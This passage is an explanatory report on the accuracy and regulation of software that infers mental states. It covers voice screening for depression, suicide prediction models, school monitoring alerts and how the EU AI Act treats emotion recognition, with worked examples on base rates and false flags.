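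A clinic that can give patients nine questions therefore has little reason to analyse their voices instead. The argument for the software is that clinics rarely ask the questions. Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, told a US advisory committee that fewer than 4 percent of primary care visits include mental health screening. In her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, she argued that software that gave no clear result for 35 percent of patients would still screen about 15 times as many people as clinics do now. That is a fair reason to want automation, but it doesn't show how many people would be helped. A clinic could also automate the questionnaire by sending it to patients' phones.

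### Newer voice tests

Kintsugi's later model did about as well and gave everyone a result. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) trained it on 23,743 people and tested it on 5,353 others, who had talked about subjects such as a favourite holiday. For depression, sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1 percent, averaged over two cut-off scores on the questionnaire.

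To check whether the model was detecting something in the voice itself, the researchers cloned the voices in 590 recordings and had each clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.3 to 61.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The voice alone evidently carries some information, although the cloning may have lost part of it. A separate model given only transcripts of people talking about their holidays reached 68.3 percent, so their words were nearly as informative as how they sounded.

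The model could barely distinguish depression from anxiety. Its scores for the two correlated at 0.999, while participants' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.846. Abramenko and colleagues do not know why. The model may be measuring general distress, in which case a clinician should not treat a flag as evidence of depression in particular.

As with stress detectors, much higher accuracy figures usually come from testing software on people it has already heard. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured this effect on interviews with 189 people. They kept the test recordings and the amount of training data the same, changing only whether the training data included other recordings of the people in the test. One model was 97.65 percent accurate with those other recordings and 58.74 percent accurate without them. The best model was 70.31 percent accurate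 on new speakers. Since 70 percent of the people in the whole collection were not depressed, software that always answered "not depressed" might have done about as well.

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested software in a setting closer to everyday use, on 2,007 recorded calls between the health insurer Highmark's members and case managers. The researchers removed the part of each call in which the case manager read out the depression questionnaire, and the software estimated the questionnaire score from the rest. The software's developer did not see the true scores for 671 of the calls until it had submitted its estimates. On the accuracy index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the severity of depression it had to detect.

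That is a good result on real conversations, but the software used words as well as sound, so it may have relied on members telling their case managers how they felt. The average questionnaire score was also above the usual cut-off for depression, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct among the general public.

Few other systems have had even this kind of test. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed 37 evaluations of voice software, almost all for depression, and included only those in which a clinician had assessed the participants. Researchers tested the software on an independent dataset in 32 percent of the evaluations and in a real clinic or community setting in 8 percent. No evaluation used a model that was fixed in advance and then run on new patients before anyone knew who was depressed.

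### What the US regulator has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. None is for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). But the summary defines mental illness to include autism, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list of AI devices.

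No such exception exists for depression. *FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), a presentation by an FDA official, gives four examples of authorised diagnostic devices, two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and two for autism. All four are prescription devices that help a clinician assess a particular patient rather than screen a population.

Kintsugi spent four years preparing an application to the FDA and compared its software with structured clinical interviews, which are a better ground truth than a questionnaire. It ran out of money before the agency reached a decision, according to *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026). The company closed and released most of its technology for anyone to use.

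### Predicting suicide from health records

Most suicide prediction models use health records, which contain far more relevant information than a face or a voice. A record may show earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays. Even so, nearly all the people these models flag do not die by suicide.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from five countries, covering more than 14 million people. Most models classified at least 80 percent of people correctly, but no more than 1 percent of those flagged went on to die by suicide, according to summaries by SMI Adviser and *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. HCPLive reported that the reviewers concluded advances in statistical modelling had done little to improve these predictions. Another 2019 review, *Suicide prediction models*,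 also judged the existing tools suboptimal.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on what the model predicts and for whom:

| Who is flagged | Outcome | Share of flagged people with that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged by most models in the 2019 review | Death by suicide | 1% or less |
| Top 5 percent of scores at mental health visits | Death by suicide within 90 days | 0.26% |
| Top 5 percent of scores at mental health visits | Suicide attempt within 90 days | 5.4% |
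| Top 1 percent of scores at mental health visits | Suicide attempt within 90 days | 11.1% |
| Patients rated high-risk on clinical scales | Death by suicide | 5.5% |

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that the 5 percent of visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48 percent of later suicide deaths, about ten times their share of visits. The other 52 percent of deaths followed visits the model had not flagged, so a clinic that gave less attention to patients with low scores could do harm.

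The last row comes from *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, in which Carter, Milner and colleagues pooled studies of risk scales. The higher figure is probably due more to the patients than to the scales, because clinicians mostly use them on people they already have reason to worry about.

More sophisticated modelling of the same records adds little. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* combined three types of model and gave them detailed information about the timing of events to reach the 11.1 percent figure, while a much simpler model reached 10.4 percent. Researchers continue to publish new models, and the models' value in assessing suicide risk is still debated, according to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025).

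A voice or a face would be much weaker evidence. Suppose 60 percent of people who die by suicide in a given year are depressed when the software tests them, compared with 8.6 percent of everyone else. If the software detected depression perfectly, a flagged person's chance of dying by suicide within the year would be about 1 in 1,150, up from 1 in 8,000 before the test. With the error rates that Mazur and colleagues measured, it would be about 1 in 4,500. The 60 percent is invented, but even at 100 percent, software with those error rates would flag more than 3,000 people for each one who died by suicide within the year.

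### When one correct flag in hundreds is enough

Supporters of suicide prediction reply that a low predictive value can be acceptable if the response is inexpensive, harmless and effective. This follows from the earlier rule that acting on a flag is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*). Few people would object to a phone call from a clinic they already attend, and the benefit of preventing a death is very large.

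Among 100,000 patients in the top 5 percent of scores, about 260 would die by suicide within 90 days. If a nurse phones each patient at a cost of $100, and the calls prevent one in ten of these deaths, the programme spends $10 million and saves 26 lives, or about $385,000 per life. If the health system instead sends all 100,000 to hospital at $10,000 each and prevents one death in five, it spends $1 billion and saves 52 lives, or about $19 million per life. It also puts more than 99,700 people in hospital who would not have died by suicide in those 90 days. The costs and success rates are invented, but both cases use the same predictions and differ only in the response.

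Counting only deaths also understates the value of a flag. About one in 19 of these patients attempts suicide within 90 days, and most clinicians would want to know about a risk that high. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* takes the same approach on a larger scale. It models lifetime costs and outcomes for US adults to find how accurate a prediction must be for an intervention to be worth its cost.

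All of this assumes that the phone calls prevent some deaths, which only a trial can show.

### Whether screening improves patients' health

A correct flag for depression helps only if the patient recovers better than they would have without it. Some patients would have told their doctor anyway, some are already in treatment, and some get better without treatment. To measure the benefit, researchers have to assign people at random to be screened or not and compare their health months later.

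Official bodies disagree about whether the benefit of screening is large enough to justify it. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, recommends that clinicians screen all adults for depression and those under 65 for anxiety, according to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025). Canada's equivalent panel recommended against routine depression screening of adults in 2013, and the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend it. For suicide risk, the US panel concluded in 2023 that it had too little evidence to recommend for or against screening.

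Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a trial of screening. The evidence review behind the US panel's 2023 decision pooled eight randomised trials with about 10,000 patients. The odds of being depressed 6 to 12 months later were about 40 percent lower in the screened groups. But many of the programmes also included extra support for patients or their doctors, which may have produced much of the improvement.

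A German trial led by Bernd Löwe, published in 2024, came closer to isolating the effect of reporting a positive screen. For each of about 1,000 general-practice patients whose questionnaire scores suggested depression, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell nobody the result, only the doctor, or both doctor and patient. Six months later, depression severity did not differ significantly between the three groups.

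These results are compatible, because screening can help when a health system adds care for the people it identifies but may change nothing without that care. The German patients' flags came from a questionnaire, which is more accurate than current voice software, so a company that sells voice screening without follow-up care has little reason to expect a better result.

### Cameras at places where suicides are frequent

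Camera monitoring at certain bridges and railway stations has advantages over screening the general public because the base rate is higher and staff can look for specific behaviour instead of inferring a feeling from a face.

The suicide researcher Brian Mishara and two colleagues compared recordings of people who had attempted suicide in Montreal's underground stations with recordings of other passengers. In their 2016 report, two behaviours identified 24 percent of the people who made an attempt and none of the comparison passengers. Other behaviours were more common but also appeared in passengers who were not in danger. This is encouraging, but the comparison group was too small to establish the false positive rate among the millions of people who use a transport network.

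An invented example shows how much the location helps. On an average day, about 1 American in 3 million dies by suicide. Suppose people cross a particular bridge 2 million times a year, and 20 of those crossings are by someone in a suicidal crisis. The base rate on the bridge is then 1 in 100,000, about 30 times the national daily rate. Suppose also that half of the people in crisis stay alone in one spot for an unusually long time, and that 1 in 2,000 of the others do the same, perhaps to take photographs.

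A camera system that detected this behaviour perfectly would produce 10 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones a year. Only about 1 percent of its flags would be right, but staff would have to check on fewer than three people a day. The flags would be a poor reason to send armed police, but a guard could ask whether the person is all right. That would take a minute of a photographer's time and might save someone's life.

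A health-record model can give a clinic weeks to respond, but a guard alerted by a camera may have only minutes. The camera is therefore of little use unless someone is watching the alerts and is close enough to reach the person.

### What happened to students whom software flagged

School monitoring software provides some of the best evidence on what happens after a mistaken flag. Products such as Gaggle, which about 1,500 US school districts use, scan what students write online for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. These signs should be easier to detect in text than in faces, because a student may state an intention outright.

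Districts still receive many false alarms. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and about two-thirds of them were not real problems, according to Futurism. A one-in-three success rate is high for mass screening. But the alerts cover several kinds of problem, so we can't infer from this rate how many of the students flagged for suicide risk were in danger.

Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in another district, in Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students had an alert between October 2023 and October 2024. That was about 10 percent of enrolment, and the share at one arts school was about one in four. Staff there called in one student over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor in the district defended even the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet students she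 did not know, which is a reasonable defence when the result is a friendly conversation.

The consequences were more serious in Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety programme over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. In a news investigation reposted by MarketBeat, Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging.

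About one alert in seven therefore led to hospitalisation. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, and others may have followed an offhand remark. The figures can't distinguish these cases, because a decision to hospitalise a student is not independent evidence that the student was suicidal. To tell them apart, clinicians would have to review each case blind.

The Polk and Vancouver figures also show how much alert rates depend on the stage at which alerts are counted. Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, averaged about one alert a year for every 800 students, while in Vancouver one student in ten had an alert. The Polk figure probably covers only alerts serious enough to reach safety officers. A district that compared the two rates directly might wrongly conclude that Polk's software was 80 times more selective than Vancouver's.

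Florida and Tennessee require schools to inform the police when a student hints at violence, according to Futurism, so a counsellor who thinks a flagged message was a joke may be unable to settle the matter with a conversation. In *Digital Dystopia*, the American Civil Liberties Union objects that school districts use information from the companies that sell monitoring software to decide whether to buy it.

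A flag leaves a record even if nobody acts on it. When reporters asked the Vancouver district what Gaggle had flagged, they were accidentally given access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, according to Newsday. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

### Consent and use outside clinics

People who would welcome a doctor's question about their mood may still object to software that assesses it without asking them. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of US adults said it was unacceptable for a social media company to monitor posts for signs of depression so that it could connect people at risk with counselling, while 27 percent said it was acceptable.

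Chang's slides describe Kintsugi's software as running in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". This makes screening easier, but patients lose the chance to decline that they have with a questionnaire. A clinic could solve most of the problem by telling patients about the software and asking for their consent, as Mazur and colleagues did with their volunteers.

An employer or insurer might screen people without asking them. Hart raises the possibility that they could use Kintsugi's freely available model without the safeguards of medicine. Chang replied that the organisations with the greatest incentive to misuse it also face the highest barriers, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. She may be right about large companies with cautious lawyers, but the model needs only about 30 seconds of speech, which any firm that records its calls already has.

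If an employer ran that model on 10,000 workers, 8.6 percent of whom were depressed, it would flag about 3,250 people, and about 2,640 of those would not be depressed. In a clinic, a doctor could rule out depression in most of these 2,640 with a short interview. A manager has no comparable test and no treatment to offer, and might pass them over for promotion.

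## How lawmakers and regulators have responded

An employer in the European Union who ran Kintsugi's depression model on recordings of staff would probably be breaking the law. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and allows it elsewhere under conditions. The rules depend mainly on where an organisation uses a system and what data the system analyses, and little on how often its flags are right.

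### What counts as emotion recognition

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Because the definition includes intentions, a developer cannot avoid the rules by claiming that a camera detects a plan to attack rather than anger. Biometric data includes faces, voices and heart rates. It also includes posture and the way a person types, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025).

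The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define "emotion" broadly, including an angry attitude, but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that warns a drowsy driver is therefore not an emotion recognition system, even if it can take control and stop the car.

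Detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice also falls outside the definition, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A broadcaster can count how often its presenters smile, for example. By the same reasoning, a street microphone that reported "distress" would be covered by the rules, but one that reported only "scream" might not be. A police officer who received the "scream" alert would still have to work out whether anyone was in danger, so the legal difference does not make the alert more reliable.

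Lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 44*, part of the Act's introductory text. They had serious concerns about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The shortcomings they listed were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These are three of the four tests in the 2019 review of facial expressions, which also included validity.

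### What the Act bans and what it allows

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the Act's bans since August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

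The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the workplace ban broadly. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers job applicants and staff on probation. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission also applies it to intentions, although Article 5 mentions only emotions. In the Commission's view, the medical and safety exceptions do not cover general stress monitoring, or software that looks for burnout or depression at work, so the employer using Kintsugi's model would have a weak defence.

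The Act usually classes emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk", which means it is allowed under conditions. The Commission's examples include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" and smartwatches that track their wearer's mood. Lie detectors used by police, border, migration and asylum authorities are also high-risk, under separate entries for "polygraphs or similar tools".

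Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, check the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure. Developers of systems that read emotions from faces should therefore examine the assumption that a scowl means anger.

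A use that meets these conditions can still be illegal under other laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a score describing someone's mental state can be personal data, and it gets extra protection if it reveals something about their health. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people. Horiuchi notes in *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) that an employer cannot avoid this restriction by having someone approve every score without really considering it.

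Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime (Taylor Wessing, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2023).

### What changed in 2026

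In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the duties for high-risk emotion readers and lie detectors from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said they did this mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance.

If a system is already on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only once its developer significantly changes the design. This exemption covers a type and model, not just individual units, so a company that lawfully sells one emotion-reading camera in November 2027 can keep selling identical cameras afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. A border agency could install a lie detector in late 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules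 applied.

The amendments to the EU AI Act did not delay its bans or the duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Until the high-risk duties begin, this notice is the main protection the Act gives shoppers or concert-goers whose emotions a company wants to read.

### An airport camera, a call centre and a school

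The next table applies the rules to some of the systems described earlier. The first two entries and the one for the school camera are interpretations, because the Commission's examples do not settle those cases.

| System | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Airport camera that scores passengers for hostile intent | High-risk, and possibly banned as crime prediction |
| The same camera pointed at airport staff | Banned, unless the safety exception applies |
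| Software that scores a traveller's credibility in a border interview | High-risk |
| Call-centre software that reads employees' voices for anger | Banned |
| Call-centre software that reads customers' voices for anger | High-risk |
| Software that infers emotion from a transcript of the call | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
| School camera that reads pupils' emotions | Banned, unless the medical or safety exception applies |
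| Software that scans pupils' messages for signs of distress | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
| Camera that warns a drowsy driver | Outside the emotion recognition rules |

The hardest case is an airport camera that scores every passenger and sends those above a threshold to the police. The workplace ban does not protect passengers, but the ban on crime prediction might. Its exception for assessments based on facts about a crime would not apply to mass screening, because the operator has no such facts about any particular passenger. The camera's legality would depend on whether scoring a face counts as profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated predictions about behaviour, so a camera whose score alone marks someone as a likely attacker may well be illegal. The operator would have a better defence, and the flags would be more reliable,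 if the system also used evidence such as an X-ray of the passenger's bag.

Passengers might never learn about the camera, because the duty to inform people does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, provided there are suitable safeguards.

Border interviews are easier to classify. The European Commission's example of a high-risk polygraph is software that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour while an officer asks questions, then gives the officer a credibility score. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview does not count as one, but iBorderCtrl probably would have. In the Commission's example, officers use the tool at a second inspection, after something has singled the traveller out. The base rate of lying should be higher there than in the main queue, but the classification would be the same in either place.

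A call centre can legally use software to track a customer's anger, perhaps to decide when to transfer the call to a human agent, but it cannot use the same software to track an employee's anger. The emotion recognition rules do not apply to either person if the employer analyses only the words in a transcript. Staff can also use emotion recognition software for their own training, as long as nobody shares the results with those responsible for personnel decisions.

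A school that used cameras to detect angry pupils would have to rely on the safety exception, perhaps by arguing that the system prevents fights. The exception's wording refers to a system's purpose but does not mention evidence that the system works. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, schools may not read emotions in admission tests, but an online language course outside a school may. Software like Gaggle is not covered by the ban because it analyses text, although alerts from this kind of software led to the involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County.

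The Act also covers some systems that measure crowds. The Commission treats a concert camera system as emotion recognition if it analyses individual faces and voices to find where the audience is becoming aggressive, even if security only sends more staff there in response. Measuring a crowd is safer for each person than flagging individuals, but the system still has to analyse individuals to produce a crowd average, and an operator could later keep the individual scores.

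### Rules elsewhere

Britain has relied mainly on general data protection law. In October 2022 its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about software that analyses emotions. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The warning created no new offence, but it showed buyers that the regulator doubted such systems could meet existing rules. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including software that infers emotions or behaviour.

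Several American laws protect data from the brain and nerves. California's SB 1223 classes neural data as sensitive but excludes information that a company infers from other sources. The law could therefore cover data from a headband that an employer uses to detect emotions from brain activity, but it would not cover data from a camera meant to detect the same emotions. Colorado's law is narrower in one respect, because it covers biological data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information from it, though Horiuchi notes that the amendment contains no detailed rules for other kinds of mental-state inference.

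UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes the widest approach. Its 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology applies the same ethical principles to any data, neural or non-neural, that someone can use to infer a mental state. Text, voice recordings and phone use could all qualify. UNESCO asks governments to consider treating such data as sensitive, and to address companies that require people to hand it over in order to use a service. The recommendation is not binding and does not specify who must prove that an inference is valid.

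In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of humanlike chatbots to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. If a user explicitly raised suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

These two duties would produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users a day and 1 in 10,000 is in a suicidal crisis. Software that inferred a crisis from general mood, with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, would flag 900 of the 1,000 people in crisis and about 100,000 people who were not. An explicit statement about suicide is much stronger evidence than a gloomy tone, so a rule triggered only by such statements should produce far fewer false alarms, though it would miss people who do not mention their plans.

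### The arguments over bans

Supporters of the EU's workplace ban argue mainly that the technology is unreliable and that workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that this imbalance of power, combined with intrusive software, could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or whole groups. The ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls it a welcome addition.

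Both arguments apply at least as strongly to borders and police stations. A traveller has less power over a border guard than most employees have over a manager, and the science is no better at an airport. The European Commission describes people at borders as often particularly vulnerable, and its *Law Enforcement* page acknowledges a significant imbalance of power in policing. Yet the Act allows emotion recognition and lie detection in both settings. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* raised this concern while lawmakers were completing the Act.

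Preventing an attack is worth far more than measuring an employee's mood, but a security system provides that benefit only if it helps to find attackers. Weak evidence is therefore as much a problem for these systems as for office ones, and the harm to someone they wrongly flag is often greater.

Other critics object that the rules depend too much on the type of data. Horiuchi describes an employer who receives a score labelling a job applicant emotionally unstable. In one case the score comes from a wearable device that records neural signals, and in the other from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. The applicant loses the job either way, but different laws may apply. Under the Commission's interpretation, the EU's emotion ban does not cover the score based on writing.

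There are good reasons to regulate text differently from faces and voices. A ban on inferring any emotion from writing could cover ordinary tools that sort customer complaints, and people sometimes state their feelings outright. In the earlier comparison with speakers' own ratings, a transcript was also more informative than the sound of the voice. But text is not a reliable guide to personality. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality traits from Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's self-descriptions. Newer models may do better. It makes sense to regulate faces and voices more strictly than text if lawmakers are worried about errors, but if they are worried about employers learning what workers feel, text needs at least as much protection because it is more informative.

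The opposite criticism is that bans block useful safety and health tools. A company might want to know when an employee is in crisis, and some employees might welcome that. The EU ban seems to do little harm of this kind at present. Drowsiness alarms fall outside it, clinics can use emotion readers for treatment, and employers can offer staff a confidential questionnaire that is more accurate than current voice software. The harm would grow if someone developed a tool that improved workers' health in a randomised trial but was illegal to use. Lawmakers could then widen the medical exception, and the Act already requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review.

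### Harm from wrong inferences and from correct ones

Horiuchi separates two ways in which inferring a mental state can hurt someone. An institution can rely on a wrong inference, or it can use a correct one to expose a secret, exploit a weakness or put pressure on the person. People who argue about false positives often assume that a correct flag is beneficial, which leaves out the second kind of harm.

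Better accuracy reduces the first kind of harm but can increase the second. In the earlier example of an employer with 10,000 workers, Kintsugi's model correctly flagged about 610 of the 860 who were depressed and wrongly flagged about 2,640 others. A perfect model would flag all 860 and nobody else, so the employer would learn of roughly 250 more workers' depression and could be certain about all 860. With the current model, a flagged worker can at least point out that about four in five flags are wrong.

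The rule for acting on flags supports the same point. If the employer responds to a correct flag by quietly denying the worker a promotion, the benefit *B* is negative for that worker, and no predictive value, not even 100 percent, can justify the flag from the worker's point of view. The employer may still gain, so a law based on this calculation has to specify whose benefit counts.

Horiuchi therefore proposes two sets of duties that can apply together. The first concerns evidence and includes testing a system on the people it will assess and letting them challenge the result. The second concerns power and includes limiting secret monitoring and giving people a real chance to refuse. An employer that made its system more accurate would still have to meet the second set, and a clinic could not justify using an invalid test by asking for consent.

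The proposal sorts systems with seven yes-or-no questions, and practices in its strictest category are presumed illegal. An airport camera that screens for hostile intent would probably fall into that category. Intention is one of the sensitive attributes on Horiuchi's list, and the police would use the score to make a major decision about the passenger. The category also requires that the screening be secret or that people be unable to reasonably refuse it. Putting up signs would remove the secrecy, but a passenger who can refuse only by missing a flight has little real choice. To get an exception, the airport would have to obtain independent authorisation and show that the screening has legal authority, that it is necessary and proportionate, and that no less restrictive method is available.

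Horiuchi acknowledges that the categories are a legal design that has not been tested empirically. Terms such as "substantial disadvantage" would also be open to dispute. Still, the scheme would treat the job applicant's two instability scores alike and would continue to protect people if the technology became accurate.

### Whether any law requires a predictive value

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to show what share of flags will be correct among the people a system screens. The AI Act comes fairly close, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probability thresholds suited to their purpose and to state their accuracy in the instructions. But a developer could meet the accuracy requirement as worded by reporting 90 percent sensitivity and specificity from a test with equal numbers of liars and honest people, without mentioning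 how few flags would be correct at a real border.

Regulators could fix this without a new law. A test that ignores the base rate is hardly suited to mass screening, and the technical standards that will detail the EU AI Act's requirements, still overdue in July 2026, could require developers to report predictive values. Some users of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the expected number of false flags would obviously belong in that assessment.

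The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, advises developers to check whether a system measures what they claim it does, including when it uses indirect signs of a trait such as honesty. This advice is voluntary. The US road-safety regulator went further when it cited the likely number of errors across all car trips as a reason for not yet requiring impairment detectors.

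Mukundan and colleagues propose a more general duty. Before relying on an AI system's claim about a person, an institution would have to prepare a "Validity Case" that states the exact claim, the evidence for it and the uses the evidence supports. An independent reviewer would examine the case. If the evidence were too weak, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim, and might have to reconsider earlier decisions.

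Their argument for demanding more than an accuracy score is partly mathematical. Let *o* be everything that testers can observe, such as videos and labels, and *z* a hidden state, such as anger. A model of how the two are related has the form

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

where *q*(*z* | *o*) is the probability that the model gives to each hidden state, given the observations. One model might link scowls mostly to anger and another mostly to concentration. Adding up the probabilities over all hidden states gives the same *p*(*o*) for both, so they fit the videos and labels equally well. More recordings of the same kind would measure *p*(*o*) more precisely but could not show which model was right. Choosing between them takes a different kind of evidence or a well-supported assumption.

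Some systems can meet this standard. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The disease has visible signs, and specialists can provide a clinically grounded reference for testing. Even then, the evidence supports only the claim that the software detects the disease in photographs. A clinic needs to test it further with its own patients before basing treatment decisions on it.

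An airport's Validity Case would be much harder to write, because it would need separate evidence for each inference from a passenger's face to a planned attack. Mukundan and colleagues would also limit the weight given to any benefit that depends on an unsupported inference. Under that limit, TSA could not have justified SPOT mainly by the harm another September 11 would cause, because it had no good evidence that its officers could find the attackers.

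Neither proposal sets a minimum predictive value, and a single minimum for every system would make little sense because a beep does much less harm than an arrest. A rule could instead require operators to publish the expected numbers of true and false flags over a plausible range of base rates. For a customs scanner, a regulator could compare those figures with the harm of a bag search, and random searches would show which base rate was most accurate. The operator of a camera meant to detect hostile intent could not supply the figures, because nobody has measured the camera's sensitivity or the base rate. If the law put the burden of proof on the operator, the regulator could refuse permission for that reason alone.
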